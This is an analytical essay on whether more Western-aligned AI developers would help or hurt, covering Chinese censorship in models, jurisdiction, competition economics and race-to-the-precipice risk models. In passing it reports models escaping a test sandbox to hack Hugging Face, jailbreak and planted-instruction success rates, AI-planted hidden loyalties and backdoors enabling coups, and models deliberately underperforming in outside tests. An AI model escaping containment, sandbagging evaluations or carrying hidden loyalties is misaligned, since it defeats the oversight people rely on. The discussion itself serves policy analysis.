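It is an open question whether retraining can remove the Chinese state's influence from a model. Testers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. The agency thinks Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in such products even under the EU's AI Act. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites another study in which censorship in DeepSeek's R1 passed to models distilled from it.

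CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, got the opposite result. It trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described "internment-type facilities". The experiment covers one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models, though none that use Chinese models.

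These findings may be compatible. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the outputs it learned from may have contained little politics. A developer who adapts the weights directly, by contrast, starts with everything the Chinese company put into them. Developers can also intervene in how the weights operate. *Refusal Steering* (2025) did this to a Qwen model, which then answered political questions it had previously refused. The model's answer about young people's views of the Chinese system was balanced rather than anti-Chinese. However, this method can only release information the model already contains, and Pan and Xu point out that Chinese online text largely lacks information about protests, so a European developer would have to add it.

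The June 2026 order is the clearest case of alignment that fails the people relying on it. Anthropic is American and publishes its principles, but its users in allied countries were relying on a company under another country's government. A company's commitments can also conflict with what its own elected government wants, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Someone who defines alignment by commitments would side with Anthropic in that dispute, while someone who defines it by democratic control might side with the Pentagon.

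### Which Western values?

Western governments disagree about what AI should be committed to. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement that discussed AI ethics. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Vice President JD Vance attacked two European laws in his speech there, the General Data Protection Regulation on privacy and the Digital Services Act on online platforms. The Trump administration also lobbied against the AI Act. Many Europeans would say that all three laws express Western values.

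Western governments disagree more deeply over speech. President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", and his AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk. A European regulator could consider a model responsible while the US government considers it ideologically biased. Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists. They argue that rules requiring neutrality invite political abuse, and that governments should instead demand openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating.

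A government's principles can also change. France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy 18 months later in opposing those rules. Kraus partly links the reversal to the rise of the French developer Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. If Kraus is right, a national developer can change its government's principles as well as follow them. A promise of "Western" principles would then be least reliable from the states with the most invested in their own developers.

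In practice the label can mean loyalty to the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He meant Chinese AI, but a Canadian or French minister could say the same of American AI. CNAS wants more countries to use American technology, but it accepts that even close allies will not depend on it completely, and it urges Washington to become a more predictable supplier. That would benefit both sides, but such a commercial partnership does not require shared values.

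### What jurisdiction decides

A developer's nationality also does not make its models safe. In the 2025 figures, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times more likely than they were to follow hostile instructions planted in the material it was working with. But these gaps reflect how much effort a developer puts into safety, and they can close. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks using planted instructions never succeeded against the Chinese model, although it still answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

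American developers have also had serious failures of control, so being based in a Western country does not ensure that a developer can control its models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked an outside target, in what CNAS calls the first publicly known incident of its kind. Open-weight models are even harder to control, whoever makes them, because anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards.

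Jurisdiction matters because it decides who can inspect a developer, sue it or compel it to change. Under China's rules, the regulator can block a release and fine or close a company. Liberal democracies have similar powers, but a developer can contest them in court and voters can replace the people who use them. Anthropic lost its case against the Pentagon, but the judges who heard it were independent of the Pentagon. A Chinese developer that wanted its model to discuss Liu Xiaobo honestly would have no comparable way to challenge the regulator.

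The power to inspect a model depends only partly on where its developer is based. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers, without the Chinese company's help. The *Nature* researchers could retrain an open Llama model but not closed ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. An open Chinese model can therefore be easier for outsiders to examine than a closed American one. But only a government with legal authority over the developer can demand its training records or question its staff.

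Courts and regulators can sometimes enforce their rules against foreign companies too, if those companies want to sell in their market. European authorities have imposed privacy fines of up to $1.3 billion under a law that applies to American firms. The EU can therefore influence how a foreign developer treats Europeans, but not whether the developer's home government lets it serve them.

A European ministry therefore gets only part of what it wants from any of today's leading models. It can keep and test its own copy of a Chinese open-weight model, but it cannot compel the developer to explain how Beijing shaped it. American developers can be fined or sued in Europe, but the ministry cannot examine the weights of a closed model or overrule an order from Washington. European law could provide all of these powers over a European frontier developer, though the ministry would then depend on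 European governments to use them well.

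## The case for more independent developers

Supporters of more AI developers give six main reasons. They hope that more developers would stop any one group from seizing power, keep AI available when a supplier fails, lower prices, expose unsafe models, serve neglected languages and values, and keep authoritarian states from taking the lead. Only some of these benefits require a frontier developer, and fewer still require a Western-aligned one.

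### Making it harder to seize power

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to take part in a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check. A head of state could acquire military robots built to put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including any that an army bought. A few officials could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. These scenarios all assume AI that outperforms the best human experts, which many researchers and industry leaders then thought plausible within five or ten years.

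More developers would help mainly against hidden loyalties and exclusive access. The argument runs as follows.

1. A small group can seize power with AI much more easily if nobody outside the group has AI of similar quality.
2. Independent developers under several governments would put AI of similar quality in other hands.
3. More independent developers would therefore make a seizure of power harder.

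An auditor has a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model with the help of an equally capable model from another developer. An army that buys robots from several companies does not give one chief executive control of them all. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), on artificial general intelligence, adds that competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best systems instead of keeping them, which keeps publicly available systems closer to the frontier. A president has limited time, so can work far less closely with each of five developers than with one.

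The same reasoning applies between countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a leading country or company could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping international rules in its favour. Forethought fears that people who seize power in the leading country through a coup could then take control of the rest of the world. A frontier developer in Seoul or Paris might enable other countries to resist the people behind a coup in Washington, though it could not prevent the coup itself.

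Having more developers offers little protection against a president who makes the army's robots loyal to himself, because he needs only one willing supplier. Forethought considers this risk serious even with several equally capable companies. Each new frontier developer also gives another set of executives and ministers the means for a coup at home. A national champion could be especially risky because it is close to the government that other institutions are supposed to restrain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers neither concentration nor diffusion automatically safe, and puts more weight on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

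Supporters can reply that other safeguards depend on having several suppliers. Forethought wants armed forces to develop their AI with systems from more than one independent company, which is impossible if only one company's systems are good enough. Buyers could also compare how readily each company's models would assist a power grab. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether that help varies with the user's nationality or language.

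An additional developer would contribute little if it were far behind the leader. Companies use new models internally for months before release, and Forethought expects a delay of that length to matter enormously once AI speeds up AI research. A developer two years behind could sell an army a weaker second system, but it would probably miss a hidden loyalty in the leader's model. The developer's jurisdiction also matters, because courts and a legislature must be able to restrain it. A developer controlled by an autocrat might limit American power abroad, but it would strengthen the autocrat at home.

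### Keeping AI available

In July 2026 much of the technology industry signed a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to shock at how close Kimi K3 came to the performance of American models. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Ergocun, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI joined late, and Anthropic did not sign.

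The letter's premise is that a few closed models create single points of failure for everyone who relies on them. Anybody can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so if more developers publish their weights, no single company can cut everyone off. The signatories asked Washington to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They were writing about American leadership and did not ask for national programmes abroad. Many of them sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models.

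Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the international version of the argument five days after the June order that shut off Anthropic's best models. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) called a monopoly of intelligence "inherently brittle" and urged governments to use a range of providers. He has a commercial interest in that advice, but he also gives buyers useful questions to ask about who decides when the model changes, whether outsiders can get into the system, and whether it would keep running if the supplier withdrew.

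The number of suppliers matters less than their independence from each other. Suppose that each of n suppliers has a chance p of failing in a given year, and that these failures are unrelated. Suppose also that there is a chance q of one event that stops them all, such as an order from a government they share. The chance that a customer loses every supplier is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

Suppose each American supplier has a 5% chance of failing independently, and there is a 2% chance that a government order cuts off all of them at once. A customer with one supplier then has a 6.9% chance of losing access. With two suppliers the chance is 2.2%, and with four it is 2.0%, so a fifth American company would make almost no difference. A supplier outside American control would remove most of the remaining risk, because the same order could not stop it. A copy of a model's weights on the customer's own machines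 would also remove most of that risk.

In July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself. It said that closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that domestic capacity may also deter a cut-off, presumably because the threat is weaker against a country with an alternative.

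Amodei set out his objections in a post for Anthropic three days after the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But developers cannot recall published weights, and he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of open models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards.

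The signatories answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. This is fairly persuasive for software, where a company can often fix a flaw soon after someone finds it, but much less so for biology. Amodei does not want a ban either, but he does want compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule would keep most of the resilience benefit, because many followers' models would pass the tests or be too weak to need them.

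Resilience rarely requires a frontier developer. A hospital that loses its usual model needs a replacement good enough to keep its systems working, although parts of cyber defence may need something better. The replacement can come from a developer that is not Western-aligned if the customer already has the weights and has tested them. Future versions from that developer are harder to rely on, so a dependable developer in an allied country would be valuable even if it were behind the frontier.

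### Cheaper and better models

The economic argument is that rivals force each other to cut prices and improve their products, and that another developer would add to that pressure, so everyone who uses AI would gain. The open-weights letter makes this argument too. There is plenty of evidence that rivals put this pressure on each other.

The leading AI developer changes often. OpenAI held first place on Arena for most of the ranking's first year, until Anthropic took it in March 2024. Several companies have held it since, including Google in August 2024 and xAI, now SpaceXAI, in February 2025. But few companies have led. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. xAI reached first place on Arena less than two years after its launch, so a newcomer can catch up, at least in the United States and with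 enormous private investment.

Stanford HAI's 2025 index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods explain much of that fall, so competition cannot explain all of it. A price war in China is clearer evidence that competition lowers prices. In May 2024 DeepSeek, then a little-known follower, offered a new model far below its rivals' prices. Within weeks Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu had made two models free.

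Leading AI developers can still charge a great deal for tasks that only their models can do. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a defence software company, argued in 2026 that open models would help customers control their AI costs, according to AsiaOne. Developers behind the leaders can take over routine work by offering open models, but this puts little pressure on prices for the hardest tasks.

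A textbook model gives a rough idea of what one more developer would add. If n identical companies sell the same product and each decides how much to supply, the price exceeds the cost of serving a customer by

(a − c) / (n + 1)

where c is that cost and a is the highest price any customer would pay. Going from one company to two cuts this margin from a half of a − c to a third, a large gain for customers. Going from four companies to five cuts it only from a fifth to a sixth. Real developers are not identical, and a national follower would count as much less than a full competitor at the frontier.

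Competition can also become strong enough to discourage innovation. In 2005 the economists Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt compared profit margins and patents in British industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Their explanation depends on how close the firms are to each other. Take an industry with two firms, and let π be the profit of a firm one step ahead of its rival. The firm behind earns nothing. If the two are level, each earns (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures how hard they compete. It runs from a half, when they share the full profit, to one, when they compete the profit away. The reward for moving one step forward is then

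level firm: π − (1 − Δ)π = Δπ

lagging firm: (1 − Δ)π − 0 = (1 − Δ)π

Stronger competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate, because getting ahead lets them escape it. It gives a lagging firm less reason, because catching up only brings it into a price war. Firms tend to stay evenly matched when competition is weak, so a little more competition encourages innovation. If competition is already strong, one firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and the discouraging effect outweighs the encouraging one.

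The American leaders are close to level, so rivalry among them probably encourages innovation. A national developer starts behind them, and the harder they compete, the less it would earn by catching up and the longer its government would have to keep funding it. The theory is a poor guide to the ideal number of developers, because it assumes two firms and varies only how hard they compete. The economist Aamir Hashmi also cast doubt on the curve in 2013, when he repeated the analysis with American data and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

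DeepSeek's price war suggests that a follower can lower prices whether or not it is Western-aligned. But improving the best available models takes a developer close enough to threaten the leaders.

### Rivals as inspectors

Supporters argue that more rivals would make AI safer. A developer's competitors have the skill to find faults in its models and a motive to publicise them, and a developer that expects such scrutiny should take more care. Forethought adds that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and may build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which are safer.

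In the best recent example of such scrutiny, researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models and invests in Anthropic, found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The discovery led to a new safeguard, but also to the worldwide shutdown in June. If reporting a fault can take a competitor's product off the market, companies have a reason to exaggerate what they find.

Competing developers can inspect only the systems they have access to. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, with reduced safeguards, in a test environment that the company wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame those human decisions and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". No competitor could have tested the setup beforehand. Forethought also warns that a company's leaders could hide how capable their internal models are, for example by having a model deliberately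 underperform in outside tests.

Customers may not reward safety either, because they find it hard to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski describe developers publicising small performance gains alongside alarming claims about the dangers of their own models. Buyers can hardly tell from this which company is the most careful. Compulsory testing with published results would help and would make competition over safety more meaningful.

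The open-weights letter proposes openness as another answer, since outsiders can examine published models and develop safeguards for them. Amodei disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Outsiders can find flaws more easily when they have the weights, but the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

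Testing a rival's released product depends more on skilled staff than on having a better model, so a developer behind the frontier can do it. A university or government institute can also do it, at a fraction of the cost of running a developer. Only the search for sophisticated hidden behaviour is likely to need AI near the frontier. A Chinese company has a strong incentive to publicise faults in American models, and outsiders can check its claims if it explains how to reproduce the faults. Western alignment would matter more if companies gave each other access to unreleased systems, because they would have to trust each other.

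### More languages and values

Gomez argues that a model trained on broad global data may work poorly in a country's language or conflict with its values, and that a foreign provider decides when to update it. If a few developers cannot serve every country well, more developers should give more people a model that suits them. Forethought makes the more ambitious argument that humanity is less likely to think carefully together about its future, or to explore many different ways of living, when only a few people control advanced AI.

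More developers may not bring more variety. Companies share web text and base models, and distil each other's models. The American, Chinese and French models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested all gave answers that favoured democratic leaders. A leading developer can also add languages or let customers adjust a model's style, often for less than it would cost to start a new developer.

Gomez would reply that the leader still chooses which adjustments to allow and can withdraw them later. That is a good reason for a country to control its own version of a model, but an adapted open-weight model would give it that control. National programmes already tend in this direction. Stanford FSI finds that they concentrate on cheaper, multilingual models for underserved markets, and that these models often handle images or speech too.

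Followers are well suited to this work, but the argument for variety fits badly with a demand for Western alignment. Someone who values variety for its own sake should welcome Thai and Emirati developers as well as French ones, even when their models reflect values that many Europeans reject. Limiting the field to liberal-democratic models would reduce that variety.

### Keeping democracies ahead

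In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military dominance or extreme repression.

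Supporters of national programmes can build on this as follows.

1. A large lead in AI could give a state lasting power over others.
2. Authoritarian states would be more likely than democracies to abuse that power.
3. More Western-aligned developers would increase the democracies' lead.
4. Democracies should therefore create more developers.

Amodei accepts the first two premises, but his remedies do not depend on the third. He wants to stop the sale and smuggling of advanced chips to China, crack down on large-scale distillation and require safety tests. He believes China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

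The distribution of computing power suggests he is right to concentrate on chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. If every other country added its capacity to the American side, the ratio would rise only to 5.7 to 1. Chip policy could have a much larger effect. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that export controls could move America's advantage anywhere between 1.7 and 30 times. These figures are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for the number of developers to matter more than chip policy.

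More developers could also shorten the lead over China. China could steal weights or distil a model from each new Western frontier developer, and a developer that published its weights would give them to China directly. A large joint effort would be more likely to extend the lead. Anton Leicht criticises separate national pushes for sovereignty but wants middle powers to build frontier models together. According to Reed, he estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is over 200 times what Britain plans to spend annually on public computing.

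Critics also attack the goal itself. Palladium argues that talk of a race pushes China to speed up, and that Chinese leaders who feared permanent subjection might also steal model weights or even attack Taiwan to stop chip production. After the American chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and set up a $47.5 billion chip fund. This fits the prediction of escalation, although China had other reasons to want its own chip industry. The physicist Max Tegmark has a more basic objection to Amodei's coalition, because he thinks the companies would lose control of their AI before any country could win such a race.

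Even a democracy that won the AI race might not stay democratic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls an extremely capable system takes over the state that built it. A single engineer who had built a backdoor into the system might be able to do this. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells to the American government and military. In its view, Amodei objects only to the wrong state having the capability, a position that may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument".

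Amodei answers that a lead allows time to slow down. Forethought agrees that a larger lead reduces the pressure to race, but notes that a government that justified its AI effort by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

How much the lead matters depends on how AI develops. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that if AI reaches godlike power, losing would be permanent. If progress stays more ordinary, the loser would be roughly where Europe is now, which would be disappointing but tolerable. The case for more Western developers is strongest in the first scenario, where a national follower would be least able to keep up. This argument requires a developer at the frontier, and it is the only one of the six that by definition requires the developer to be Western-aligned.

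### If most newcomers are followers

Developers that trail the leaders can keep AI available in an emergency, hold down the price of routine work and serve neglected languages. They can also find some faults in other companies' models. None of this requires them to be Western-aligned, though a customer may have good reasons to prefer a supplier that answers to independent courts.

Western alignment matters most for preventing a seizure of power and for keeping democracies ahead. Developers behind the frontier, including today's national programmes, contribute least to both goals. Advocates who want national programmes to add Western-aligned competition at the frontier therefore rely on the two arguments that today's programmes support least.

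A government that funds a trailing developer for the more modest reasons should care less about its rank on an index and more about whether the developer publishes its weights, whether customers can run its models without foreign permission, and whether it serves people whom the leaders neglect. The first dependable developer of this kind outside the United States and China could be very useful, but a tenth would add little unless it offered a language or a source of chips that the others lacked.

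Developers behind the frontier would become more useful as a check on power if the leaders slowed down. A developer two years behind could close much of the gap during a long pause if it kept its funding and could still buy chips. Governments that wanted this protection would have to fund such developers well before they knew whether a pause would come.

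## How the number of competitors changes safety incentives

An extra developer can make AI more dangerous by causing a disaster itself or by pushing its rivals to take more risk. The fourth premise of the case for national programmes is that the benefits of more developers outweigh this danger. Nobody has yet observed a race to build AI that could cause a catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and one recent experiment on volunteers.

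### Repeated chances of disaster

Suppose that every project to build very powerful AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that the outcome of one project has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of n projects causes a disaster is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk is 14% with three projects and 26% with six. It grows because there are more attempts, even if nobody cuts corners.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the assumption that the projects' risks are independent is doubtful. Developers hire each other's staff, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways. If they all relied on a safety method with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail or succeed together. If their risks were perfectly correlated, the overall risk would stay at 5% however many projects there were. If half of each project's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes,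 six projects would give about 17%. A newcomer that copies the leaders' safety methods therefore adds less risk than one that uses its own untested methods. However, different methods have a better chance of exposing a flaw that the leaders share.

The first project to build very powerful AI safely might also protect everyone else by using it to repair vulnerable software, detect dangerous behaviour in later systems or help governments stop a reckless developer. If this protection were complete, only the first project's 5% risk would count. If it worked half the time, the total risk from six projects would be about 16%. The first project would need time to put the protection in place before the next one caught up, so close competition makes the protection weaker. The first project might also need a great deal of power over other developers, which many advocates of more developers want to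 prevent.

The biggest weakness of the calculation is that it keeps the risk per project fixed. If rivals inspected each other so well that the risk per project fell from 5% to 2%, six projects would have a combined risk of 11%, compared with 14% for three projects at 5%. If competition instead doubled the risk per project to 10%, the combined risk for six would be 47%. The effect of competition on each developer's care can therefore matter more than the number of projects.

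### A race that only the winner's safety decides

The best-known model of this effect comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out its mathematics concisely. The model assumes that the first team to build transformative AI determines the outcome for everyone, so only the winner can cause a disaster.

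1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It measures how quickly the team could build the AI if it ignored safety.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s.
3. The team with the highest score wins, and avoids disaster with probability s.
4. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

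The quantity e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad, so it has nothing to lose by risking a disaster to win.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its own safety until these two are equal:

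s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

A leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but not if it is only just ahead. If its lead is at least e, it chooses complete safety.

Extra teams raise the danger on average because they shrink the lead. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). The average risk of disaster, as long as μ is no larger than e, is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

The table gives the risk for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas that Bova and colleagues provide. A larger μ adds a term for races in which the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety.

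| Number of teams | Risk with enmity of 1 | Risk with enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |

With full information, each additional team raises the average risk if there is any enmity between teams, but by less than the one before. If safety precautions slow a team only a little compared with the differences in capability between teams, the risks are much lower but still rise with the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.4 and μ = 4, for instance, they are 10% for two teams and 22% for five.

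In this model, the danger depends only on the top two teams, so the average effect of adding a team is a poor guide to the effect of a particular newcomer. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk is 40%. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing, but adding one with 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 80%. A newcomer could also make the race safer by jumping far ahead of the others.

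The table also supports an argument for Western alignment. Five teams with low enmity are slightly safer than two that would hate to lose to each other. If OpenAI would mind losing to a French developer much less than losing to a Chinese one, friendly newcomers should be less dangerous than hostile ones. But the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, and a French entrant would not make American and Chinese developers any friendlier to each other. Companies in allied countries can also have strong commercial reasons to fear losing.

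Sharing the prize would reduce enmity more directly. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. If three teams with an enmity of 1 all pledge half of their winnings to causes they value 60% as much as winning themselves, the risk under the formulas above falls from 75% to 61%. That is lower than the risk with two teams and no pledge. The stakes can therefore matter more than the number of teams, although all the teams would have to join and keep their promises.

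Information about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared teams that knew no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. They found that more knowledge could raise the overall risk, presumably because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a clear reason to cut back on safety. Public rankings of models may have this effect, even though customers and regulators find them useful.

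### How Gan calculates the pressure to hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all of them. Each laboratory devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses how much to devote to making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

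The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, but it gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control each new level of capability. With Gan's main figures, the second effect is larger, so going more slowly saves lives.

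Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk from month to month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and one of 1.39 means 75%. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB)

The symbols have these meanings:

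- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a laboratory values a gain that arrives a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one laboratory wins.
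- B is what each laboratory is worth without the prize. Gan makes the prize three times as large.

Putting in the numbers gives the required cut for each month of delay:

two laboratories: 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0%

three laboratories: 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3%

four laboratories: 4 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6%

A figure of 5.0% means that cumulative hazard falls by 0.05, not that the probability of catastrophe falls by five percentage points.

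The formula has two parts because a laboratory has two reasons to hurry. First, it bears all the losses from its own delay but counts only its share of the danger that the delay removes, and that share shrinks as more laboratories join. Second, it risks losing the prize to a rival, and each new laboratory adds to that risk. If a rule slowed all laboratories equally, their chances of winning the prize would not change, and reducing the danger by 0.25% a month would justify waiting.

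| Case | Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75% for three laboratories is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model's own results are the changes from that starting point when Gan varies the number of laboratories or the rules. The earlier model also gave 75% for three teams with an enmity of 1, but this is a coincidence.

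Going from two laboratories to three adds 22 percentage points, and going from three to four adds 6. A fifth adds nothing in this version, because four laboratories already put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research. At least three American companies compete closely today, so the next entrant might do less damage than it first appears from the table.

### Does each newcomer bring its own hazard?

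The table leaves out the chance of disaster that each extra laboratory adds. Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the laboratories, so adding one would not change the total if they all kept to the same pace. This isolates the effect on incentives. The assumption would be realistic if most of the danger came from flaws the laboratories shared.

Gan also tries a version in which the hazard per laboratory is fixed, so each new laboratory adds to the total. The cut in hazard that a laboratory demands is then 7.5% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. It falls after three because the prize stays the same size while each newcomer brings more existing business that a catastrophe would destroy. Laboratories may therefore slow down a little as others join, but total risk still rises with each addition in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, because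 the added hazard outweighs the extra care.

A fourth laboratory changes the others' behaviour in opposite ways in the two versions, but it makes the world more dangerous in both. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than any particular percentage.

The size of the prize, κ, may matter as much as the number of competitors. With three laboratories, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two laboratories at the original value. Doubling κ raises it to 81%, the same as for four. This result could support the case for national programmes if a new developer made it easier for customers to switch, since being first would then be worth less. If a fourth laboratory halved κ by joining, the required cut in hazard would fall from 8.3% to 5.8%. Gan holds κ fixed as laboratories join, so the model cannot show whether a newcomer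 would reduce it. A newcomer that sold interchangeable services would be more likely to do so than one trying to win the whole market.

### Open source, restraint and the White House accord

In Gan's model, complete openness slows the laboratories to the pace that a common rule would set. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, and each would have to take into account the full danger it added.

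These conditions require all the laboratories to share their discoveries immediately. National programmes that publish open weights would not achieve this, because one follower's finished model reveals little about what the leaders are working on. Gan notes that even a short delay before publication restores some of the advantage of being first, that private research restores more, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

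Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction if the rule bound all three. If one laboratory instead adopted a milder limit, using at most 10% of its computing power for capability research, it would achieve 30% of the gain from applying that limit to all three.

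More competitors also make it less likely that others will follow a careful laboratory's example. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows a little, the others slow too if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two laboratories, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others. With four it is 8, and the others would speed up if they still had computing power to move into research. Adding a developer can therefore weaken the example that a cautious one hopes to set.

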